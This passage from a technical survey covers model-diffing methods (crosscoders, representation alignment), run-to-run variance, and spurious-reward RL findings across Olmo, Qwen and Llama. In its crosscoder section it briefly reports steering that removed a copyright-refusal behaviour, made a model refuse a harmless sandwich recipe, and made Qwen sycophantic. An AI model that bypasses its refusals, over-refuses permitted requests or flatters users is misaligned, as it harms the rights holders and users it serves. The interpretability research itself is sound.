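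The penalty can cause this in two ways. One is complete shrinkage, which removes a feature's vector from the model where the feature is weaker. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's. If λ is 0.6, the loss is lowest when the crosscoder shrinks both contributions by 0.3, leaving 0.7 and 0. This raises Δ from 0.85 to 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

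In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in the two models. The penalty is the same whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same text, so it gives the crosscoder no reason to use the shared one. The researchers found such pairs, with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

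They developed a test called latent scaling to detect both problems. It takes the vector of a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β that best fits each model's activations:

β_base = argmin Σ ‖β *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ − *a*‖²

They compute β_chat in the same way from *b*. A ratio β_base/β_chat near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction and to the reconstruction error shows which of the two problems occurred.

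Their remedy is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on vector length. For a batch of *n* inputs, it keeps the *nk* largest values of *f*ᵢ(‖*u*ᵢ‖ + ‖*v*ᵢ‖) and sets the rest to zero. Most of its chat-only features passed the latent scaling test. The researchers saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning.

They also tested whether these features caused the chat model's behavior. They took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ from each crosscoder, added features from this set to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the higher-ranked half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. With the L1 penalty, the higher-ranked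 half did no better than the lower. The BatchTopK crosscoder labels features better, but it still doesn't fully account for the difference between the models. Using all its features closed 59% of the gap over full replies, and the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

### Crosscoders for separately trained models

Crosscoders don't require shared axes, so they should also work on separately trained models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was dense and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. A standard crosscoder labeled many features as shared even though their vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They concluded that the crosscoder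 overstated how much the models shared.

That doesn't follow, because separately trained models have unrelated axes, so even a shared feature would normally have a cosine similarity near zero. Their solution makes the problem worse by forcing some shared features to use the same vector in both models. They then counted 3,226 features as exclusive to the dense model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, but some of these may exist in both models along different directions. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid have different widths, so their features couldn't have identical vectors anyway.

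Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, had a different concern. A shared feature reduces the error for both models while taking up only one place in the dictionary, so an ordinary crosscoder favors shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, had found that the exclusive features it does learn tend to respond to many unrelated things. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features, which can help reconstruct only one of the models. They compared two pairs:

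| Pair | Exclusive features they found |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism in Llama; alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen |
| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Copyright refusals and a ChatGPT identity in GPT-OSS; alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in DeepSeek's model |

The copyright feature is the most impressive, because the researchers hadn't known about the difference beforehand. Weakening it made GPT-OSS try to reproduce copyrighted text, though usually inaccurately, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

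They tested the method on artificial data with known answers, where it recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than other crosscoders but usually produced more false positives. They also used the shared features to translate a direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, and the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic too. To check whether a feature was exclusive, they carried its vector to the other model with a separately learned linear map, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the results were. All the features in the table received the maximum score for exclusivity, but a feature would also score well if the linear map translated it badly.

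Some of the findings varied between training runs. Across five runs with different random seeds or different amounts of space for exclusive features, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates for further testing.

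The number of exclusive features can't measure how different two models are, because the researcher decides how much space to reserve for them. Two copies of the same model would probably fill some of that space too. "Cross-architecture" means that the method can handle different architectures, not that architecture caused the differences. Llama and Qwen come from different companies and were trained on different data, which is a much more likely source of political features than their architectures.

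### Methods for the Olmo pair

| Method | What it assumes | Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | The same axes | Impossible, since the widths differ |
| CKA | The same inputs and similar relative strengths | Useful for a first look, in its debiased form |
| Learned rotation | The same arrangement of words or inputs | Suitable, if tested on words left out of the fit |
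| Jacobian-lens word directions | A shared vocabulary | Well suited |
| Effects of interventions | Comparable outputs | Well suited, with strength scaled to each model |
| Crosscoder | Features active on the same text | Suitable for finding candidates; use BatchTopK |

For Olmo 3 Base and Think, direct cosine similarity and a BatchTopK crosscoder are the natural choices. For the architecture pair, word directions are the best starting point. The shared tokenizer lets a researcher use the whole vocabulary instead of only the words common to several tokenizers.

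All the language models in Murphy and Brostow's study are transformers, so we don't know whether the approximate rotation extends to hybrids. A researcher could test this by fitting a rotation after each of the 32 layers of the Olmo pair. If the fit were worse after the Gated DeltaNet layers and recovered after each full-attention layer, recurrence would probably be the reason. A steady decline with depth would be harder to interpret, because the models also differ in width and normalization.

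### Shared structure or shared text?

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on nearly the same text, and any network that predicts that text well has to learn that "dog" and "puppy" appear in similar places. If the two models' representations agreed closely, that would suggest that the change of architecture made little difference, but it wouldn't show that language models in general converge on the same ones.

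The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes this broader claim. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it, representations become more alike as networks grow, even across different kinds of data, which suggests they are converging on one statistical model of reality. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that paper's results imply that some of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations. Shuffling the words reduced CKA to 0.002, so chance can't explain much of Murphy and Brostow's result, and shared text is a more serious alternative explanation.

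As a control, Murphy and Brostow removed whatever agreement between the models simple word statistics could predict. The statistics were counts of which words occur together in WikiText and GloVe vectors, an older word representation based on similar counts. CKA fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. But language models learn much more from text than which words occur together, and the control didn't use the models' own training data, which probably overlaps a lot between them.

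Their stronger evidence comes from image classifiers that had never seen text. These models sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes, and each class has a direction in the network, much as a word does in a language model. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on some of the classes and their English names, then used them to carry over the directions for other classes. This worked both ways for all 437 pairings of an image classifier with a language model, but the effect was only 20% to 23% as large as with the receiving model's own direction. When they steered the image classifiers, about two thirds of the effect also applied to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was the general category. The classes come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, so language still influenced what the classifiers learned to distinguish.

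For language models, the open-sci-ref models would allow a more direct test, because pairs of the same size can differ only in their corpus. A researcher could measure how well the word directions in such a pair agree, then compare that with the agreement in the Olmo pair, which has nearly the same text but different architectures. If the open-sci-ref models agree less, the choice of text probably affects word directions more than the choice between these two architectures. The difference in size shouldn't matter much, since Murphy and Brostow found that agreement leveled off at around 1 billion parameters. If the open-sci-ref models agree more, the result will be harder to interpret, because several of their corpora draw on the same web crawl and the models may have started from the same random weights.

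## When is a difference between two models larger than chance, and what caused it?

Training a language model involves chance because the starting weights are random and the training text is shuffled. If Ai2 trained Olmo 3 7B again with the same recipe but a different random seed, the new model would have slightly different scores and different activations. A difference between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid is evidence about architecture only if it is larger than the differences caused by changing the seed.

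### One pair, many prompts

Suppose a researcher trains probes on Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 to detect mistakes in written solutions to math problems. The probe is right on 74% of solutions in Olmo Hybrid and 70% in Olmo 3. Testing more solutions would make her more certain about these two networks, but she still wouldn't know whether Olmo 3 would have scored 73% if it had been trained a second time, because she has only one trained network of each architecture.

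*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a model artifact, meaning one particular set of weights, from the training procedure that produced it. In its example, a model scores 0.35 on a measure of gender bias, and further training with a debiasing method lowers this to 0.25. A new model trained with the method from the start scores 0.30. The method may work less well when used from the start, or the new model may have begun from unlucky weights.

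Let *D* be the measured difference between two architectures, *m* the number of training runs for each and *n* the number of prompts. Then, roughly,

Var(*D*) = 2σ²_run/*m* + σ²_prompt/*n*

Here σ_run is the standard deviation between copies of one recipe, and σ_prompt is how much the difference varies from prompt to prompt. If σ_run is 2 points and σ_prompt is 50 (both invented), the standard errors are:

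| Runs per architecture | Prompts | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.7 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.9 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.0 point |

Suppose a researcher tests one run of each architecture on 10,000 prompts and finds a 4-point difference. If she counted only the variation between prompts, she would calculate a standard error of 0.5 points, making the difference eight standard errors. If she also counted the variation between runs, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors.

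Studies that compare one training run per architecture can attribute partly random differences to the architecture. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the same problem in studies that take one output per prompt and attribute partly random differences to the prompt. It calls this the fixed-effect fallacy, a term psychologists use for a similar mistake.

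### How much do copies of one recipe differ?

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia suite to ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run's seed determines both the starting weights and how the training text is shuffled into batches. Average accuracy was mostly consistent between runs, but individual answers often differed. On multiple-choice questions, agreement with the original run settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

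Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and drops in accuracy. If a researcher's only transformer had been one of these, she could easily have concluded that another architecture was much better. Ai2 published the training logs of both 7B Olmo models, so a researcher comparing them can at least check for spikes.

For models the size of the Olmo pair, the best estimates come from Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7B models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The last column below is calculated from their standard deviations and assumes a normal distribution:

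| Benchmark | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Gap that two runs would exceed about 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.9 | 1.11 | 3.1 |
| BigBench Hard (varied reasoning) | 29.1 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 39.7 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 25.9 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.6 |

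At the end of pretraining, Olmo Hybrid led Olmo 3 by 3.6 points on BigBench Hard, which is more than different starting weights would usually produce, according to estimates by Madaan and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because the Olmo models were trained on almost 30 times as much text as the models in that study, and the order of the text differed between the two Olmo models. But Madaan and colleagues found that the spread caused by starting weights stayed fairly constant as scores rose, so their estimates may hold for longer training.

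They also report that the standard deviation between runs is generally well below the 95% confidence interval from the limited number of test questions. That comparison is misleading because the interval extends about two standard errors to each side. On BigBench Hard, it extends 1.07 points to each side, which implies a standard error of about 0.55, less than the standard deviation of 0.87 between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found that training variation was about twice the error bar that papers usually report.

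The spread also depends on what the researcher measures. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT and tested how they matched pronouns to people. Accuracy was steady at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2, but the correlation between the models' gender bias and real employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the bracket training raised average benchmark scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A researcher with only one seed could have reported that it either helped or harmed grammar.

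Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how much an internal measure varies. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by training 50 copies of each of their small transformers, which had two to eight layers, and five copies of each version of the 12-layer GPT-2-small. They matched each attention head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average cosine similarity of these matches fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity was also lower on longer prompts.

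So if the middle attention heads of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid matched with a similarity of 0.70, the heads of two copies of Olmo 3 might match no more closely. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads, but they measured it with CKA, which has a different scale from cosine similarity, so we can't say how much more stable it is.

Other internal measures vary less. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and the probes' accuracy changed similarly over training in different runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in every copy of Pythia-14M. A claim about when such heads appear, or how well a probe works, will usually need fewer copies than a claim about one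 particular head.

An architecture comparison would ideally include several runs of each architecture. The small Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models mentioned earlier, which share a corpus, come close. Bali and colleagues report six runs of each, so a researcher can compare the differences between architectures with the differences between runs of the same architecture.

Even three runs per method help if the spread between runs is small. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two training methods with three runs each, and the worst run with one method beat the best run with the other. Chance alone would separate the two groups this completely 10% of the time, counting a win for either method. The size of the gap is more convincing, because the two methods' average pass rates differed by 4 to 5 percentage points, while the original run differed from the average of the two new ones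 by at most 0.15 points.

### When there is only one training run

Nobody seems to have trained a second copy of Olmo 3 7B or Olmo Hybrid 7B. A substitute that takes little compute is to measure how much the result changes between neighboring checkpoints near the end of training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) tested this on 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten differing in starting weights and ten in data order. It defined noise as the standard deviation of the last *n* checkpoints' scores divided by their average. Benchmarks that were noisier between checkpoints were also noisier between runs, with an *R*² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

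These correlations show which benchmarks are noisier, but not how noisy they are. *R*² would be just as high if the variation between checkpoints were half the variation between runs on every benchmark. The estimate also needs many checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues report that 20 were enough to get within 20% of the true standard deviation on most benchmarks, but they drew those 20 from a set of 30 whose standard deviation they treated as the true one. With 20 independent scores from a normal distribution, the estimate would be that close only about 78% of the time.

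Neighboring checkpoints are an even weaker substitute for separate training runs when the measure is internal. They have the same starting weights and have read almost the same text, so they keep the same axes and mostly the same heads, which separate runs don't share. Checkpoint variation is therefore best used as a minimum. Researchers should ignore a difference between two models that is smaller than this variation, but a larger difference could still be due to chance. Averaging the measurement over several late checkpoints removes some of the noise between checkpoints.

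Another option is to train several small copies of both architectures with Ai2's public data and code. But small models can vary more than large ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias runs at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is 0 when two models' probabilities *p* and *q* are identical.

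The copies became more alike early in training, while they were learning how common each word is, then diverged as they began to use context. After about 2,000 steps, copies of the larger models slowly converged again, while copies of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. A threshold for chance differences based on tiny models may therefore be too strict and lead a researcher to dismiss a real difference at 7B. It can also be too lenient, since the only two outlier runs in PolyPythias were at the largest size.

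Fehlauer and colleagues also found that copies disagreed more about rare words than common ones, and more about nouns and verbs than function words. A study of factual knowledge should therefore measure the baseline disagreement between copies on names and facts, because a baseline from ordinary text would probably be too small.

For questions about post-training, a researcher can repeat just the fine-tuning with several seeds. This takes much less compute than repeating the pretraining, but it measures only the variation that fine-tuning adds, because all the repeats start from the same base model and share any chance effects of its pretraining.

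### Two architectures before and after a training stage

Sometimes the question is whether a training stage has the same effect on two architectures. This calls for a crossed design, which uses four models: each architecture before and after the stage. The result of interest is the interaction, or the difference between the two differences. For the two versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid that Ai2 trained with SFT, it is

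Interaction = (Hybrid Think − Hybrid Instruct) − (Olmo 3 Think − Olmo 3 Instruct)

If the hybrid is better by the same amount in both versions, its advantage cancels. So does any accident of pretraining that affects both versions equally. *Olmo Hybrid* gives the scores needed to calculate the interaction:

| Test | Olmo 3 Think SFT | Olmo 3 Instruct SFT | Gap | Hybrid Think SFT | Hybrid Instruct SFT | Gap | Interaction |
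|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 67.1 | 7.8 | 80.5 | 71.9 | 8.6 | +0.8 |
| BigBench Hard | 84.1 | 51.0 | 33.1 | 84.6 | 47.3 | 37.3 | +4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 7.2 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 8.8 | 46.4 | −4.0 |

The gap between Think and Instruct is 4.2 points wider for the hybrid on BigBench Hard and 4.0 points narrower on AIME 2025.

An interaction can appear or vanish when the measurement scale changes, because a percentage point is a larger change in log-odds near 90% than near 50%. Here the interactions have the same signs in log-odds (+0.10, +0.19 and −0.32), but the MMLU result looks less trivial, since the hybrid's gap is 10% wider than Olmo 3's in points and about 26% wider in log-odds.

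An interaction is also noisier than a simple difference because it combines four scores rather than two. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2σ. With the spreads Madaan and colleagues measured, that would be 1.1 points on MMLU and 1.7 on BigBench Hard. The MMLU interaction could therefore easily be chance, while the one on BigBench Hard is about 2.4 standard deviations from zero. Those spreads come from base models, though, and fine-tuned models may vary more or less. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 4 points is little more than one problem.

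The interaction is also negative on the other mathematics tests in *Olmo Hybrid*: −2.2 on MATH, −3.4 on AIME 2024 and −4.3 on Omega. Agreement across four tests makes it less likely that the AIME 2025 result is due to chance on a few problems. But all four tests use the same four models, so the pattern could still come from chance variation in training.

The gains from DPO differed more between the two models. When Ai2 applied it to the Instruct SFT models, Olmo 3 gained 18.3 points on BigBench Hard and the hybrid gained 10.0. On AIME 2025, Olmo 3 gained 13.2 and the hybrid gained 1.4. On AlpacaEval, which rates chat answers, the hybrid gained more (30.7 against 21.5). Ai2 used the same DPO data for both models, so this is a better comparison of how the architectures respond to a training stage.

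### Is architecture the cause?

Because each Instruct model started from the Think SFT checkpoint, the gap between them measures what a reasoning model loses when it is trained to answer briefly. Measuring how much reasoning training added would instead require a comparison with the base models.

The hybrid's Think SFT data also differs in its tool-use examples, each of which Ai2 repeated three times. GPT-4.1 generated most of the new reasoning traces, and the traces for web-search questions came from an earlier Ai2 project. The interactions could partly reflect this data. Since the datasets are public, a researcher could fine-tune Olmo 3 on the hybrid's version and recalculate the interactions.

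The crossed design can't yet cover all of post-training, because *Olmo Hybrid* describes only early work on RLVR for the hybrid. Comparing Olmo 3's final Think model with the hybrid's Think SFT checkpoint would mix the effect of architecture with those of DPO and RLVR.

Numerical error could also produce an interaction, because small errors build up in the hybrid's recurrent state as it generates text. Besides compilation, Ai2 had to switch off cascade attention, a shortcut for prompts that begin with the same text. Any remaining error should hurt the hybrid's Think scores most, because Think models write much longer answers than Instruct models and the errors have more time to grow. That would make the interaction on mathematics negative even if both architectures had learned equally well.

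Ai2 used the safer settings for its published scores, so this may explain little of the −4.0. But its developers say early post-training results were sensitive to other decoding settings. A researcher could also store the hybrid's state in 32-bit precision, then repeat the test with a different batch size. If the AIME interaction moved toward zero, software would be a likely cause.

Another explanation the developers suggest for the hybrid's weaker mathematics is that Ai2 designed the post-training data for Olmo 3. They point to research showing that the strongest teacher doesn't always produce the best student, and the most suitable teacher could depend on the base model. If the data does suit the hybrid poorly, training on different examples could remove the weakness.

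### Crossed designs for internal measures

The crossed design also works for internal measures. For the Olmo pair, a researcher could run the base and Think SFT versions of each model on the same human-written solutions, without a chat template, and measure the strength of a backtracking direction. The next step would be to compare how much that strength changed from base to Think SFT in each architecture.

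This avoids much of the difficulty of matching components between architectures, because she compares only the sizes of the changes and doesn't need to know which head in Olmo 3 corresponds to which head in the hybrid. Within each architecture, the Think model is trained from the base model, so she can usually follow the same direction or head through training.

The sizes still need a common scale. Suppose the direction has these average strengths:

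| | Base | Think SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The interaction is −1.0, but the strength doubled in both models. It is plausible that the hybrid's activations are smaller, because the two models seem to normalize differently. If so, training had the same effect on both. Taking the logarithm of each strength before computing the interaction makes it zero. Another solution is a measure with a natural scale, such as a probe's accuracy on new text.

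Refitting the lenses also adds error. If refitting one lens varies its measurement by a standard deviation of 1 point, refitting all four varies the interaction by a standard deviation of 2 points.

### Separating prompts, runs and families

With data from several training runs, a researcher can estimate each source of variation in one statistical model:

score = average + architecture + stage + architecture × stage + family + run + prompt + error

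The architecture × stage term is the interaction. Family, run and prompt are random effects, meaning the analysis treats those in the study as a sample from a larger population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalize beyond them. Treating models as fixed is fine for a claim about Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid themselves, but a claim about transformers and hybrids in general requires treating runs as random too.

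The equation above lets runs and prompts differ only in their average score. The effect of a stage may also vary from run to run, and leaving this out makes the result look too certain. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding random slopes in such cases, which let the size of the effect vary. In the R package lme4, the full model would be:

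`score ~ architecture * stage + (1 + architecture * stage | prompt) + (1 + stage | run) + (1 + architecture * stage | family)`

Analyzing models separately shows which ones have an effect, while analyzing them together estimates its average size. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) does both, testing 41 models on 192 short stories in which a character either sees or doesn't see someone move an object. In the separate analyses, 14 models reliably changed their predictions according to what the character knew. The researchers then analyzed all 41 together, with a random slope for each model, and found that the character's knowledge shifted the log-odds of the answer by 1.5 on average, with a standard error of 0.37.

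That standard error may be too small, because the 41 models come from only five families and so aren't 41 independent observations. A random slope for each family would allow for this, although five families are too few to estimate the variation between them well. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with six models. Its check also allows each model a different average but assumes the effect is the same size in all of them, so it provides little evidence about whether a seventh model would show the effect.

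Sellam and colleagues offer a simpler method, the Multi-Bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Draw a new set of training runs from the original set, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a new set of test examples in the same way.
3. Calculate the difference between the two groups of models on these runs and examples.
4. Repeat many times and see how much the difference varies.

*The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis* used the multi-bootstrap to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 runs of each and 60 occupations. Resampling both runs and occupations gave a *p*-value of 0.132, so the difference could easily have been chance. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling only the runs gave 0.005. Ignoring either source of variation would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

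Researchers should keep models from the same pretraining run together when they resample. In a crossed design with several runs per architecture, they would resample each run's Think and Instruct versions as a pair, and draw the transformer runs independently of the hybrid runs.

Neither method can estimate run-to-run variation from a single run of each architecture. The bootstrap would draw the same run every time and give a variation of zero, and lme4 couldn't separate the effect of architecture from variation between runs. The researcher can instead calculate how much runs would have to vary for chance to explain her result. The 4.2-point interaction on BigBench Hard would not be significant at the usual 5% level if the standard deviation between runs were about 1.1 points or more. The 7B base models that Madaan and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of 0.87 points, so the interaction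 would still be significant if fine-tuned models vary by the same amount, but not if they vary by a third more.

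## Does the finding hold in a third model family?

A researcher can use enough prompts and training runs to establish that two models differ without learning whether similar pairs from other developers differ in the same way. A third-family check tests this by repeating the comparison in a model family that wasn't used to produce the finding. If the finding concerns a pair of models, the check needs a pair too. For example, a difference between Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 Think has to be checked in another base model and its reasoning version. Far fewer models are suitable for checking a claim about architecture, and the older Pythia and Mamba models may be the best available.

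### What has to recur

Researchers often report that a finding "replicates" without specifying what recurred. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott proposes five ways in which a component of one model can correspond to a component of another. The examples below use the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B and its reasoning version:

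| Correspondence | What recurs | Example of a claim about another family |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Adding the direction makes the reasoning model backtrack |
| Positional | Where it is | It works best about a third of the way through the layers (layer 10 of 32 in Llama) |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | The base model has it before reasoning training |
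| Relational | How it interacts with other components | Later layers turn it into backtracking only in the reasoning model |
| Configurational | Where it lies in weight or activation space | It forms similar angles with other directions, such as one for doubt |

Trott illustrates the configurational axis with a kind of attention head that always occupies the same region of weight space. Different model families have unrelated coordinate axes, so only the shape can recur across them, such as the angles between word directions that Murphy and Brostow compared.

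Trott thinks two circuits probably need to match only in function to count as the same. Other kinds of correspondence make the claim more specific, and a finding can easily hold for one kind and fail for another. He tested this with heads that attend to the previous token, in nine copies of Pythia at each of four sizes. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the copies explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous token. Their positions were much less regular. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others.

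The claim that these heads appear after about 2 billion tokens held up well, but the claim that they are in layer 3 failed even between copies of one model. But all the copies share a corpus and a recipe, so the timing could still differ in another family. Trott also identified the heads by their attention patterns and didn't test whether the models' predictions depend on them, so the functional axis remains untested.

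The evidence that induction heads generalize is stronger. According to Trott, earlier work found them in models of many sizes, emerging at similar points in training, sitting at similar relative depths and working with previous-token heads in the same way. He suggests this is because continuing a repeated sequence helps predict the next token, which every language model is trained to do. The similar circuit in Mamba, which has no attention heads, fits this explanation. A backtracking direction is probably less general, since a model needs one only if its training text contains enough backtracking.

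### Random rewards and Qwen

The clearest example of a result that failed outside its original model family comes from reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, rewarding its answers at random instead of checking them. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1.

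A repeat of the experiment covered eight more models. Wrong labels also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. With random rewards or wrong labels, the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse. Both OLMo 2 models did improve with correct rewards, so the training itself worked on them.

This mattered because many researchers were testing new reward schemes mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues retested two of these schemes, one that rewards the model's most common answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not help other models. A researcher who checked only a second Qwen model would have seen the result replicate.

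#### Amplified habits

Shao and colleagues suggested that random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. They attributed this to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on the probability cancel on average between the two limits, but the net push is upward below the lower limit and downward above the upper limit.

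*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this favors likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so any net push it gets is upward. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both of which it can reach, so the pushes balance.

One change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was that the share of answers with Python code rose from 65% to over 90%, even though the model couldn't run the code. Before training, about 61% of its answers with code were right, compared with roughly a third of those without, so more code meant a higher score.

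The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, wrote code in 92% of its answers but was less accurate with code (40% right) than without it (62%). Training on wrong labels improved this model while making it write less code. Both Qwen models therefore improved with wrong labels, but through opposite changes in how they solved problems. On Trott's axes, this is a case of a behavior recurring without the same mechanism behind it.

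#### Memorized test questions

Wu and colleagues proposed that Qwen's pretraining data included the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problem.

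They also considered whether Qwen is simply better at mathematics, which might let it benefit from noisy training. If so, random rewards should also help on problems it had never seen. They generated arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step versions. Only correct rewards produced steady gains, and the researchers concluded that contamination was the main cause.

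Part of the original gain also came from the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower with its chat template than without it, and much of the apparent improvement only made up that difference. Anyone comparing model families on such a task should measure each model's starting score with more than one prompt format.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorized answers inside the network. They took problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterward, then copied activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer. Copying feed-forward outputs restored far more correct answers than copying attention-head outputs. The effect remained strong up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They could also raise or lower the model's score on the contaminated tests by strengthening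 or weakening particular feed-forward neurons in these layers.

Llama showed no such pattern, so spurious rewards don't create this circuit in every model. The result is weaker evidence that Llama lacks a similar way of retrieving memorized text, because Llama had barely memorized these problems and had little to retrieve. A fairer test would use passages that Llama has memorized. Yan and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B completes the same test problems, so a newer Qwen model would not have been a clean check either.

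#### Olmo 3 as a negative control

If contamination explains the gains from random rewards, a model that has never seen the test shouldn't benefit from them. Ettinger and colleagues used this to test their data cleaning. After removing overlaps between Olmo 3's training data and the evaluation problems, they trained the base model on random rewards. Its scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark they used. Outsiders can also check the cleaning by searching Olmo 3's training data.

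In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train OLMo 2 checkpoints from throughout pretraining and midtraining, with newly generated school arithmetic problems for both training and testing. From a checkpoint early in midtraining, accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points, because four of eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Olmo 3 also showed large gains, at a later point in its midtraining. Memorized answers can't easily explain these gains because the problems were new.

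In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. So the prompt seems to have elicited an ability the model already had.

These gains are fragile. Across the twelve midtraining checkpoints, only 15 of 96 runs with random rewards ended at 50% or more. When Mao and colleagues also required the answer to be in the requested format, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 fell to zero. The models produced more correct numbers, but this isn't a clear improvement in mathematics.

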